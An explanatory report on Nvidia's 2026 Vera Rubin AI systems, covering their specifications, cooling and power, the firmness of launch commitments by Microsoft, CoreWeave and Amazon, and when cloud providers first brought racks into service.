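# The first announced customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin: Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon

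## What is a Vera Rubin system, and how does it reach a cloud customer?

Vera Rubin, named after the astronomer, is the 2026 generation of AI computers from Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run many of the largest AI models. It succeeds Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia launched it on 5 January 2026 and named the companies that would deploy it first, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business) and CoreWeave, a younger firm that mainly rents out AI hardware. These companies install the machines in data centers and rent the computing to others. There are several steps between finishing a chip and offering a service that customers can order, and companies that call themselves "first" with Vera Rubin often mean different steps.

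The machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the computer processes an enormous body of text or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions improve. In inference, the finished model produces answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does thousands of these operations at once, while a CPU, the general-purpose processor in any computer, handles the more varied work around them.

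### From one chip to a rack

The Rubin GPU has two pieces of silicon, each about as big as a chip factory can print in one exposure, and eight stacks of fast memory beside them, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* (2025). In its launch press release, Nvidia (2026) rated the GPU at 50 petaflops for inference, or 50 million billion operations a second.

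That rating is best read as a ceiling. It applies to NVFP4, Nvidia's format for storing each number in only four bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the format gives up precision for speed, and small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor to limit the loss. Nvidia's specification table lists 4 petaflops for the same GPU in 16-bit formats, less than a tenth as much. The 50-petaflop figure is also "sparse", meaning it assumes the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. For NVFP4 training, Nvidia gives a "dense" figure of 35 petaflops, which doesn't assume any skipping.

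A Vera Rubin Superchip combines two of these GPUs and a Vera CPU on one module, which delivers 100 petaflops. The CPU has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes (TB) of memory, about five times what one GPU has. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), a technical blog post that separates Nvidia's specifications from its marketing claims, explains that when the GPUs run short of memory, they can move part of the KV cache, a model's growing record of the conversation, into the CPU's memory. CPUs also run the programs that an AI agent writes or calls on. An order for 100,000 Superchips is an order for 200,000 GPUs, which is easy to miss when companies announce their plans in different units.

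A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with two Superchips each, for a total of 36 Superchips, or 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and a "spine" of 5,000 copper cables at the back connects the trays. The rack has 1.3 million components in all, according to Nvidia's technical post on its design.

The rack's headline numbers are its per-GPU figures multiplied by 72. Each of the rack's 72 GPUs delivers 50 petaflops, for a total of 3,600 petaflops, or 3.6 exaflops. At launch, Nvidia listed NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s per GPU, which comes to 259.2 TB/s for the rack and which Nvidia rounded to 260 TB/s.

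Nvidia has since lowered its bandwidth figures for Vera Rubin. At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had quietly edited the specification sheet. *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), a Russian trade report by ServerNews based on the American site ServeTheHome, gives the details. NVLink bandwidth fell from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU, which brings the rack's total to 216 TB/s. The speed at which each GPU reads its own memory fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, while the petaflops figures did not change.

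This matters because a GPU has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce a token, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. chuanli11 calculated from the January figures that Rubin's memory was 2.74 times as fast as that of GB300, the later of the two Blackwell racks. With the final figure, the ratio is about 2.4. That is still a big step, but comparisons from before November 2026 generally use the higher numbers.

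### Why Nvidia sells it by the rack

A large model does not fit on one GPU. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes (GB), and a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. The 72 GPUs in a rack have 20.7 terabytes in total. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If those sub-networks sit on different GPUs, the GPUs must exchange data constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. NVLink lets software treat the whole rack almost as one giant GPU. HPE (2026), a server maker that sells its own version of the rack, markets it for models with more than a trillion parameters.

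A compute tray's NVLink connections are useless without the spine and the switches, and the tray draws its power and coolant from the rack. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* is a catalogue entry for the complete cabinet, which has a single model number and includes the trays, switches, power supplies and cable cartridges.

Buyers who need less can choose the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server board that links eight Rubin GPUs by NVLink. It works with ordinary x86 processors from Intel or AMD, so a company can keep software written for them. Server makers also offer it with Vera CPUs. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a version that fits nine to a rack, for a total of 72 GPUs. HPE's version holds up to 128 GPUs per rack, according to StorageReview's *HPE Cray GX5000 and AI Factory Get NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Neither rack is equivalent to an NVL72,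 because NVLink joins the GPUs only in groups of eight.

The table combines Nvidia's specifications with ServerNews's figures for the NVL8. The NVL8's 400 petaflops is eight times the rating of one GPU.

| | Rubin GPU | Superchip | NVL72 rack | HGX Rubin NVL8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin GPUs | 1 | 2 | 72 | 8 |
| CPUs | none | 1 Vera | 36 Vera | x86 or Vera |
| NVFP4 inference, petaflops | 50 | 100 | 3,600 | 400 |
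| GPU memory | 288 GB | 576 GB | 20.7 TB | 2 TB |
| NVLink at launch, TB/s | 3.6 | 7.2 | 260 | 28.8 |
| NVLink now, TB/s | 3 | 6 | 216 | 24 |

An Ethernet or InfiniBand network connects the racks. It gives each GPU 0.45 TB/s, less than a sixth of what NVLink provides, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. Nvidia's reference layout, the Vera Rubin POD, has 40 racks and 1,152 Rubin GPUs. At 72 GPUs per NVL72, only 16 of those racks are NVL72s. The rest hold CPUs, storage, network switches and a separate type of inference chip, so the number of racks in a room is a poor guide to the number of GPUs. GIGABYTE sells a similar pod of 20 racks, eight of them for computing.

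### Power, weight and cooling

Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts (kW) per NVL72 rack. Manish AI, a personal site and a weaker source, gives a range of 187 to 227 kW, which would fit with Nvidia's account of racks that can run at either a lower power setting or their peak. GIGABYTE's parts list is also consistent with these figures, since the copper bar that distributes current inside the rack carries up to 5,000 amperes at 54 volts, or 270 kW, which leaves some margin above 227 kW.

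How many GPUs a given supply of electricity can power is much less settled. Supermicro plans on 1,152 GPUs for every 5 megawatts (MW), including the supporting equipment, or about 23,000 for 100 MW. Nvidia lists 40,000 for the same 100 MW. That works out to 180 kW for each set of 72, which is below the bottom of Manish AI's range, so Nvidia presumably assumes racks that seldom run at full power, in a building designed to its own plan. An estimate of the number of chips based on a data center's megawatts can therefore be off by a factor of nearly two.

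The rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), according to Nvidia. Its base is 1.2 by 0.6 metres, so the load on the floor is about 2.5 tonnes per square metre. ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a report on a delivery to Microsoft, adds that the rack is fragile despite its weight and needs special transport and a data center prepared for the load.

Liquid does all the cooling, and the trays contain no fans. Coolant enters the rack at 45°C, absorbs heat from metal plates on the chips and passes it to the building's water loop through a separate distribution unit. The temperature is deliberately high so that simple outdoor radiators can shed the heat, with little need for chillers, which use a lot of power. In many climates the outside air stays below 45°C all year. Nvidia estimates that using coolant at 45°C instead of 35°C saves enough power to run up to 10% more racks on the same supply.

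An older data center that cools its servers with air can't take a Vera Rubin rack without changes. It needs pipes, distribution units and water clean enough to meet an industry standard, as well as heavier wiring and perhaps a stronger floor. The power supply must also handle sudden swings in demand, because thousands of GPUs working on one job tend to start and pause together. Nvidia has put capacitors in the rack to smooth these swings and claims that they cut peak current by up to a quarter. Nvidia also promises that data centers already designed for liquid cooling can switch to Vera Rubin without redesigning their cooling. That is plausible, but a site may still lack enough electricity.

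### The companies that rent it out

Few AI developers want to build all this themselves. The research firm Bernstein has warned that the price of each rack will reach $9.1 million, according to a headline on Wccftech. A suitable building takes years to plan, connect and fill. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and owners of the old one bear the loss in value. Renting turns much of this into a running cost, and a startup can begin work as soon as its provider has a machine free. Some developers both build and rent. The French company Mistral, for example, is adding thousands of Rubin GPUs to its own computing service.

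The cloud providers are of two types, hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out all kinds of computing and also use a great deal of it for their own products. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger and mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia listed the two groups separately in its launch release, with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle first, and then CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale as "NVIDIA Cloud Partners". HPE aims its version of the NVL72 at neoclouds and offers help with data center design, which a hyperscaler with its own engineers would need less.

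### From first silicon to a service on sale

**First silicon** is the first batch of a new chip to come back from the factory. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the first Rubin GPUs from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were in Nvidia's labs and that he expected mass production about a year later. First silicon shows that a factory can make the design, but gives little indication of how many chips in a batch will work.

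**Samples** come next, and Nvidia and its partners test them. Problems can still appear in production even when the samples are good. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design Spec Issues* cites reports that a metal heat spreader for Rubin Ultra, a later chip, warped too much once high-volume production began, and that Nvidia changed the design.

**Bring-up** means switching on the first complete systems and getting them to work. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia was doing this in its own labs in January 2026. A reporter later saw a rack there running work for OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab*. This is good evidence that the machine can run real software, but its designers were at hand and the building was made for it. A cloud company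 has to repeat the bring-up on its own site, and a photograph of a delivery shows only that the company can now start.

**Validation** comes next, and tests the rack together with the network, cooling and software around it. After Nebius received its first rack in Finland, it set out to verify "the entire stack" before customers used it, according to a July 2026 Nvidia post. Passing means that a rack is fit for use, but not that the company can run a thousand of them. A speed test at this stage measures the hardware before any paying customers are using it.

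**Production systems** come from regular manufacture. When Nvidia wrote on 5 January that Rubin "is in full production", it most likely meant the chips. Nvidia promised products only for the second half of the year in the same release, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) reported that Nvidia had all six types of chip back from the factories and expected volume production of racks in the second half. In July Nvidia was still "ramping into full production". Nvidia also lowered the bandwidth figures after several clouds had racks running, so the product was not final even then.

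A **preview** opens the service to selected customers. In July, Google Cloud was running its first Vera Rubin instance (the unit in which a cloud rents out a computer) for one London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, whose cofounder described it as "early access". An outside customer doing its own work is stronger evidence than any test by the supplier, but other customers may not have been able to order the same instance.

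**General availability** is when the cloud company releases the service to customers at large, usually with published terms and support. It is little indication of how many machines customers can get. The service may run in only one region, and a few large customers may have reserved most of the machines in advance.

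## What did Nvidia and its customers announce in January 2026?

Jensen Huang presented Vera Rubin on Monday 5 January at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas, and Nvidia published a press release the same day. Nvidia had already shown the machine in March 2025 at GTC, its own conference, as the "Vera Rubin NVL144", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The 144 counted pieces of silicon, two per GPU. Nvidia later went back to counting GPUs, so 2025 articles about an NVL144 describe the rack now called the NVL72. In January, Nvidia added the list of companies that would use the machines and the detailed specifications, which many people had expected only at the next GTC two months later, as insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026) noted.

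### How firm was each commitment?

Nvidia named about 40 companies in the release, from Microsoft to makers of storage software. The wording and the companies' expected roles differ a good deal from group to group.

Microsoft and CoreWeave are the only cloud customers in the summary at the top of the announcement. Microsoft's Fairwater data centers "will scale to hundreds of thousands" of Superchips, and CoreWeave will be "among first to offer NVIDIA Rubin". According to separate passages further down, Microsoft is to install NVL72 racks in its next data centers, including future Fairwater sites. CoreWeave is to start adding "Rubin-based systems" to its cloud in the second half of 2026 and run them with Mission Control, its software for operating large groups of machines.

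Nvidia said Microsoft's sites would "scale to" the stated quantity but didn't say by what year. CoreWeave has a starting date but no stated quantity. The date isn't very informative, because Nvidia didn't expect Rubin products from any of its partners before the second half of the year. The CoreWeave wording is also less specific about the product, since "Rubin-based systems" could include servers with eight GPUs as well as full racks.

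The next group is the eight cloud companies that Nvidia said would be "among the first" to deploy Vera Rubin instances in 2026: AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. Nvidia used the firm wording "will be" and gave a year, but a company could meet that commitment by running one instance for one customer at the end of December. Nvidia didn't rank the eight, so readers can't tell from this sentence which would be first.

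A longer list has 26 organizations that Nvidia "expected to adopt" Rubin. It combines three shorter lists from elsewhere in the release: the eight clouds, five server makers and 13 AI labs. The server makers (Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro) build Rubin machines to sell to others, so "adopt" means something different for Dell than for Microsoft. Nvidia's wording is weakest for the labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Elsewhere in the release, Nvidia wrote that they "are looking to" Rubin to train larger models and serve them more cheaply. Some labs also rent from the clouds. OpenAI, for example, is a CoreWeave customer (CIO Dive, 2026), so their two places on the list may partly refer to the same machines.

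The release also includes statements from 12 executives of partner companies, none of whom mentions a number of chips or a date. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that adding Vera Rubin GPUs would "empower developers and organizations". Mike Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, said he was "excited to add it to our platform". Elon Musk of xAI called Rubin "a rocket engine for AI". The statements show that the companies were willing to be publicly associated with the product and that Intrator planned to offer it, but they are little help in estimating how much anyone would buy.

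| In Nvidia's release | Microsoft | CoreWeave | Amazon (AWS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the opening summary | yes | yes | no |
| Among the eight first clouds | yes | yes | yes |
| Has its own passage | yes | yes | no |
| Quantity | "hundreds of thousands" of Superchips | none | none |
| Site | future Fairwater sites | none | none |
| Start | 2026 | second half of 2026 | 2026 |
| Executive quoted | Satya Nadella | Mike Intrator | Matt Garman |

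On launch day, Microsoft's cloud business wrote that the racks would go into its current Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as well as future ones (Microsoft Azure, 2026). Nvidia had mentioned only future Fairwater sites. In most of the post, Microsoft argues that its buildings are ready. Its engineers had already redesigned the power supply and cooling loops with these racks in mind, and they can swap server trays without much rewiring. This is useful evidence because the racks demand a lot of a building. But the post gives no date or number of chips, so it doesn't confirm the "hundreds of thousands" in Nvidia's release.

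The post also makes the unit a little less certain, because Microsoft Azure put the Superchip at 50 petaflops "per chip", which is Nvidia's rating for a single GPU and half its rating for a Superchip. This is probably loose wording.

### Amazon's place in the announcement

Nvidia's two lists that include Amazon Web Services (AWS) are alphabetical, so AWS comes first in both. Amazon is missing from the opening summary. Apart from the lists, it appears only in a statement by Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, who said that Rubin on AWS "represents our continued commitment to delivering cutting-edge AI infrastructure" and offers customers "unmatched choice and flexibility". Garman assumed that AWS would have Rubin, but didn't say how many GPUs, in which data centers or from which month.

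"Choice" may have been a deliberate word, because Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. They fill its biggest AI data center, where Anthropic trains models on half a million of them, according to R&D World. Amazon probably kept a low profile in Nvidia's release because only Microsoft and CoreWeave had agreed with Nvidia on something more specific to announce. Amazon's wish to promote its competing chips is a weaker explanation. Google, which also has its own AI chips, likewise appears only in the lists and in a statement by its chief executive, but so does Oracle, which buys its AI chips from others.

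Many news reports named Amazon as a Rubin customer, in wording that ranged from weaker than Nvidia's to stronger:

- RTÉ's *Nvidia CEO Huang says next generation of chips in full production* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that CoreWeave would be among the first to have the systems and that Nvidia "expects" Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet to adopt them too. This undersells Amazon, which Nvidia had also put among the first.
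- CIO Dive made the same split, with CoreWeave as one of the first to offer Rubin and AWS among the companies "expected to utilize" it.
- CRN Asia listed AWS first among the large companies whose support Nvidia had "touted".
- Ynetnews' *Nvidia launches Rubin platform to power next wave of AI* called AWS and 14 other companies "early adopters". No one outside Nvidia's labs had a system to adopt yet.
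- Neowin's *CES 2026* (2026) wrote that AWS and the other hyperscalers "will be adopting" Rubin in the second half of 2026. That is a reasonable inference from two separate sentences in the release, but Nvidia had only given 2026 for AWS.

Other reports did not mention Amazon's plans. Constellation Research's *Nvidia touts Rubin platform production, hardware advances* (2026) singled out Microsoft and CoreWeave. A Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) said "Microsoft Corp. and other large providers" would be among the first customers. It mentioned AWS only as one of the handful of customers that already account for most spending on Nvidia-based computers.

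RTÉ, CIO Dive, CRN Asia and Ynetnews added no quantity, site or month for Amazon, and none of them quoted anyone at Amazon beyond the release. The five articles that name AWS all draw on the same two lists, so they are not independent evidence. Those lists are nearly all the evidence about Amazon from January 2026. Amazon announced much larger and more definite orders later in the year.

### What a named customer had agreed to

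The announcement omits some basic facts about the sales. Nvidia gave no price for a GPU, a rack or an hour of rented time. The only quantity is Microsoft's vague total, and it isn't clear whether that describes an order already placed or the eventual capacity of the buildings. Delivery dates are given only to the half-year, and Fairwater is the only site named.

Being on Nvidia's list most likely means that a company has talked with Nvidia about Rubin, intends to use it and doesn't mind saying so in public. It doesn't oblige the company to buy anything, and the list doesn't give the products, quantities, prices or delivery dates that a signed purchase order normally would. Companies that buy on this scale may well have had contracts with Nvidia by January, but they would ordinarily keep those confidential, and the release doesn't show which companies had them.

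Nvidia's announcement ends with two passages on its legal status. The first, for investors, classifies the statements about future products and partners as "forward-looking", a term from American securities law for forecasts, plans and expectations. The law gives companies a "safe harbor" for such statements. If a company labels a forecast as a forecast and warns of the main risks, shareholders will generally find it hard to sue just because the forecast turned out wrong. The passage explicitly covers Nvidia's expectations about "third party arrangements, including with its collaborators and partners", which include the customers' plans. Among the risks, Nvidia listed manufacturing defects, its dependence on other companies to make and test its products, and an "unexpected loss of performance" when those products are built into systems. It also disclaimed any duty to update the statements,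 except where the law requires it, so it wouldn't have had to correct the list if one of the 26 companies had quietly dropped its plans in March.

In the second passage, which covers the products, Nvidia said that many were still in development and would be offered "on a when-and-if-available basis", meaning that customers would get a product or feature only if and when it came out. Nvidia added that its statements were not "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", that it could change the timing at its sole discretion, and that it would not be liable if it delivered late or not at all.

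Technology companies routinely attach language like this to their announcements, so it doesn't suggest that Nvidia doubted its schedule. It does mean the release can't be treated as a contract, though it wouldn't cancel the terms of a purchase contract if there was one. Nvidia also can't commit Microsoft to anything by writing that Microsoft "will deploy" something. Only Microsoft could make that commitment, and its own launch post doesn't mention an order.

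The rollouts could still be smaller than planned. Futurum's *At CES, NVIDIA Rubin and AMD "Helios" Made Memory the Future* predicted that their size would depend on "fabrication capacity and customer financing, not the quality of the architecture". In other words, the customers wanted the chips, but TSMC had to be able to make them and the buyers had to find the money. In its release, Nvidia did not explain how it would divide the first machines among the eight clouds hoping to get them early.

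### Ten times cheaper, with a quarter of the GPUs

Nvidia based its case for buying Rubin on two comparisons with Blackwell. It said Rubin would reduce the cost per token of inference by "up to" a factor of ten and could train mixture-of-experts models with "4x fewer GPUs", meaning a quarter as many.

Cost per token is the cost of owning and running a machine for some period, divided by the number of tokens it produces in that period. Companies usually state it per million tokens. If a new rack costs twice as much per hour as the old one, it has to produce 20 times as many tokens per hour to make each token ten times cheaper. Nvidia published no price, so outsiders could not check the claim in January.

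The training figure compares the number of GPUs needed to finish the same job in the same time. If a company needs 64,000 Blackwell GPUs to train a model in a month, it should need only 16,000 Rubin GPUs. The total price and electricity use may fall by less than the number of GPUs, because a Rubin GPU may cost more and draw more power than a Blackwell GPU.

According to the launch figures in CRN Asia, a Rubin GPU has five times Blackwell's NVFP4 speed for inference and 3.5 times its speed for training. Its memory is 2.8 times as fast and its NVLink connection twice as fast. The fourfold training claim is close to what these figures suggest, since faster memory and connections could plausibly add the 14% or so needed beyond the 3.5-fold gain in raw speed. The tenfold inference claim is twice the largest of these ratios, so the rest of that gain has to come from how the parts work together,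 from software and from the choice of what to compare.

Huang said in the keynote that the chips have only 1.6 times as many transistors as their predecessors. According to RTÉ, he said the performance results depend in part on a proprietary kind of data that Nvidia hopes the rest of the industry will adopt. He presumably meant the four-bit format NVFP4, so a customer whose model loses too much accuracy at four bits would see a smaller gain.

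The release has no test conditions for either figure, but Nvidia gave some for the same two claims in a June 2026 datasheet. The cost comparison uses a single model, Kimi K2-Thinking from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The baseline is GB200, the older of the two Blackwell racks. By January, Microsoft and others already had the newer GB300, so a company deciding what to buy next should have expected a smaller improvement. Nvidia's chart plots cost against how long a user waits, and the gap between the two machines varies with the wait. "Up to" presumably refers to the widest gap.

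The training figure is even more hypothetical. Nvidia labelled it "projected performance" and calculated it for a model with ten trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month.

Nvidia also projected that the smaller NVL8 server would produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the equivalent Blackwell server. According to a footnote, the comparison uses the sparse version of NVFP4 for Rubin and the dense version for Blackwell. Sparse figures are generally higher, so part of the gain may come from this mismatch.

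The figures aren't necessarily wrong, but they are Nvidia's own projections, made under conditions it chose, and they describe a favourable case that many customers won't match. Nvidia's wording has also become firmer. In January it claimed a saving of "up to" tenfold, but in its June datasheet and a later blog post it dropped the "up to" and gave the cost as one-tenth. Reporters mostly repeated the January figure as Nvidia gave it, but Ynetnews printed a factor of seven without explaining the difference.

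### Why name customers so early?

The reporters who asked about this mostly explained why Nvidia unveiled the product early and said less about why it named buyers. The two are related because naming customers makes a product that nobody can order yet look more certain.

The most common explanation for the early unveiling was competition. Semafor (2026) saw it as a sign of an escalating contest in which Google's own AI chip, the TPU, had become a serious alternative. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) called it a marketing strategy "surely meant to scare competitors", since the chips were still at least half a year away. Nvidia's closest rival, AMD, presented its own rack, Helios, at the same show. A cloud company planning a building for late 2026 has to choose its hardware well in advance, so Nvidia clearly benefits from telling it early what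 the alternative to Helios will be and which other cloud companies have already signed up.

The announcement was also aimed at investors, since some people on Wall Street doubted that spending on AI could continue at its current pace. Advisor Perspectives described the early details as part of a push "to keep the industry hooked on its hardware". CRN Asia connected the launch to fears of a bubble, which Nvidia had been answering with a forecast of $500 billion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin products over 2025 and 2026. Having Microsoft, Amazon and Google as named buyers makes that forecast easier to believe. R&D World argued that if the cost of tokens fell by a factor of ten, as Nvidia claimed, customers could more easily earn back what they spend and would have less reason to design their own chips.

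TechSpot reported that analysts took the announcement as a sign that development and manufacturing were on track. The list had no legal force, but it put some pressure on Nvidia, which would have embarrassed itself in front of its largest customers if it had named eight cloud providers for 2026 and then delivered to none of them.

The customers had their own reasons to appear on the list. Cloud companies compete for the same AI developers, and demand for computing exceeded supply. Microsoft had told investors the previous autumn that it would be short of capacity throughout its financial year, according to CIO Dive. A developer who sees a cloud company named "among the first" knows that it will have the newest machines, and may decide to wait for them, or at least not to sign a long contract elsewhere. This probably mattered more to CoreWeave than to Microsoft or Amazon, because renting out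 GPUs is most of its business.

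## When did working systems arrive, and who had them first?

In January, the only Vera Rubin machines reported to be working were in Nvidia's own labs. Microsoft switched on a rack for testing in March, and at least four other cloud providers had one by the end of July. The first production systems reached Microsoft in August. Nvidia counts its first shipments in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

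### What "full production" meant

Jensen Huang told his CES audience on 5 January that the new chips were in "full production". Reuters' *Nvidia says next-gen Rubin AI chips in full production* (2026) repeated this in its headline but reported that the machines were expected only "later this year". Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported a more modest claim by Huang at the same event, that all six of the platform's chips were back from the manufacturers and customers would deploy them in the second half of the year.

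Huang thus reported the first chips and volume production on the same day, about half a year before anyone could expect a finished rack.

The time it takes to make a rack helps explain the gap. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of processing steps, and a batch typically spends three months or more in the factory. The chips are then joined to their stacks of memory and tested. After that, server makers assemble the racks and run each one for a while to catch faulty parts. A rack delivered in August probably contains chips that TSMC started in the winter or early spring. Nvidia could therefore be paying for chips in volume in January without having any racks to sell.

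Nvidia confirmed production in January and sampling in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. That order is a little odd, because samples usually come before volume production in case a customer's tests uncover a fault that requires a change to the chip. Either Nvidia started volume production before outsiders had finished testing, accepting that it might have to scrap some chips, or Huang used "full production" loosely. Both may be true. Starting early is a reasonable risk for Nvidia because it loses far more from a late product than from scrapped chips.

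"Full production" has no agreed definition, and Nvidia kept announcing it. On 16 March, Nvidia (2026) said that "seven new chips" were in full production, one more than in January. The addition was presumably the Groq 3, an inference chip with its own type of rack in the March line-up. On 31 May, Nvidia (2026) announced that the platform was "ramping into full production", a stage that should come before full production itself. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) noted the repetition with a dry "again".

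The sequence makes sense if Nvidia meant chips in January and March and complete systems in May. The May release is mostly about the companies that assemble the machines. Nvidia listed Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and more than 20 others as being in "full-scale production", and counted over 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partners in Taiwan alone. Near the end, under "Availability", Nvidia added that production shipments would begin "this fall", which was more useful to a company waiting to rent a Rubin machine than all three announcements of full production.

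### Who was testing in Nvidia's labs?

Nvidia executives told Reuters in January that AI firms were already testing the chips in Nvidia's labs. Reuters didn't report which firms they were, how many there were, or whether they were using whole racks or a few chips.

In tests of this kind, engineers from the AI company usually start by running one of their own models on the early hardware, on site or remotely, and checking that its answers match those from the old machine. They had a particular reason to check with Rubin, because its highest speeds depend on the less precise NVFP4 format. They then look for parts of the program that run more slowly than they should. Nvidia's engineers can often fix these in the drivers or in the software libraries the model uses, but in a bad case they have to change the hardware.

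By testing in Nvidia's lab, an AI company can have its software ready when it gets its own machines, and Nvidia can find faults that its own tests would miss. But a company that tests there has not necessarily bought anything. It also learns little about reliability, since a handful of systems running for a few weeks can't show how often something will break among thousands running for a year.

OpenAI comes closest to being a named tester. Tom's Hardware's reporter saw a rack in Nvidia's lab running OpenAI's work, but that was on a later visit, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was one of the firms the executives meant in January. Anthropic, Meta and xAI are also plausible, since Nvidia had listed all four labs as interested in Rubin, but nobody has confirmed any of them.

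### The first racks at the clouds

In March, Microsoft became "the first cloud to bring up" a Vera Rubin NVL72 for validation, and in August it delivered the first production systems in its data centers, according to its 12 November post *Join NVIDIA and Microsoft at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026). The March rack must therefore have been an early unit. Microsoft didn't say where the rack was or how long the tests took.

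Oracle and CoreWeave had racks by mid-June. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 stigao u Oracle i CoreWeave* (2026), a Serbian news report of 18 June, described them as among the first to receive the system for testing and validation. Mahesh Thiagarajan, the executive vice president who runs Oracle's cloud business, had posted photographs of the rack. Oracle was still working with Nvidia to get the system ready for commercial use as soon as possible. The report doesn't mention Microsoft, which by its own account was about three months ahead.

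On 21 July Nvidia published its first list of clouds with running racks. The next day, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the list named CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Nvidia's post now also names Nebius. Nvidia most likely added it around 24 July, the date of an entry reporting that Nebius had "recently received" its first rack in Finland.

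The companies listed as "running" systems were at quite different stages. Google's rack was already doing research work for Ineffable Intelligence, whose cofounder Lasse Espeholt said his team was "up and running almost immediately". CoreWeave had used its rack for a speed test, and Nebius was still checking its whole system before letting customers in.

Mitchell called the July news the "commercial arrival" of the platform, which seems a few weeks early. In its November results, Nvidia dated the start of shipments to the quarter that began on 27 July, after the list came out. Microsoft was on the list, but says it got its first production systems only in August. So the racks running in July were almost certainly early units at Microsoft, and very likely at the other clouds too.

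### Was Microsoft first, or CoreWeave?

Microsoft's claim appears to conflict with Nvidia's July post, in which Nvidia credited CoreWeave with being "the first AI cloud to bring up and validate Vera Rubin NVL72", after months of joint engineering. There are two ways both claims could be true.

One reading depends on the term "AI cloud", which Nvidia tends to use for companies that specialize in AI computing. In the same post, Nvidia described Nebius as an early entrant among "AI clouds", and in January it had listed the neoclouds separately from the hyperscalers. On this reading, Microsoft was the first cloud of any kind and CoreWeave was the first neocloud.

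The claims also describe different stages. Microsoft claims to have brought up a rack *for* validation, which means it had switched the machine on and could begin the tests. Nvidia claims that CoreWeave brought up a rack *and* validated it, which means the tests were over. CoreWeave could have started after Microsoft and still finished before it.

The published dates don't show whether CoreWeave finished validation before Microsoft. CoreWeave had its rack by 18 June at the latest and had validated it by 21 July, but Microsoft has never published a date for the end of its own tests. If Microsoft finished in May, for example, CoreWeave was first only among the specialists. If Microsoft was still testing in July, CoreWeave may have been the first of all the clouds to finish. That would be slow for Microsoft, which had a lead of up to three months, but it is possible because the earliest units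 tend to have the most faults and Microsoft had to fit the rack into a very large cloud with its own network and security systems. The simpler explanation is that "AI cloud" has its narrow meaning, which covers only the specialists.

The claims came from interested parties. Microsoft was promoting a conference it was about to hold with Nvidia. Nvidia sells to both companies and has good reason to let each of them be first at something. Neither claim is about selling a service, and other cloud providers did better by that measure.

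### From production racks to services on sale

Microsoft's production systems arrived in August, slightly before the "fall" date Nvidia had promised in May. Hyperscalers then brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

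The improvement is plausible. Vera Rubin is Nvidia's third generation of machines built to the same basic rack design, so cloud providers already had suitable buildings, tools and trained staff. Nvidia also removed the cables, hoses and fans from the compute tray, and claims this cut tray assembly from hours to one minute. With fewer loose parts, the trays should have fewer faults to fix after delivery.

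But the month leaves out much of the work. Microsoft took five months to get from its first bring-up to its first production systems. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) reported that three months later, in mid-November, Microsoft was offering outside customers only a preview. The month most likely runs from the arrival of production racks to their first regular use, which may well have been by the cloud company itself.

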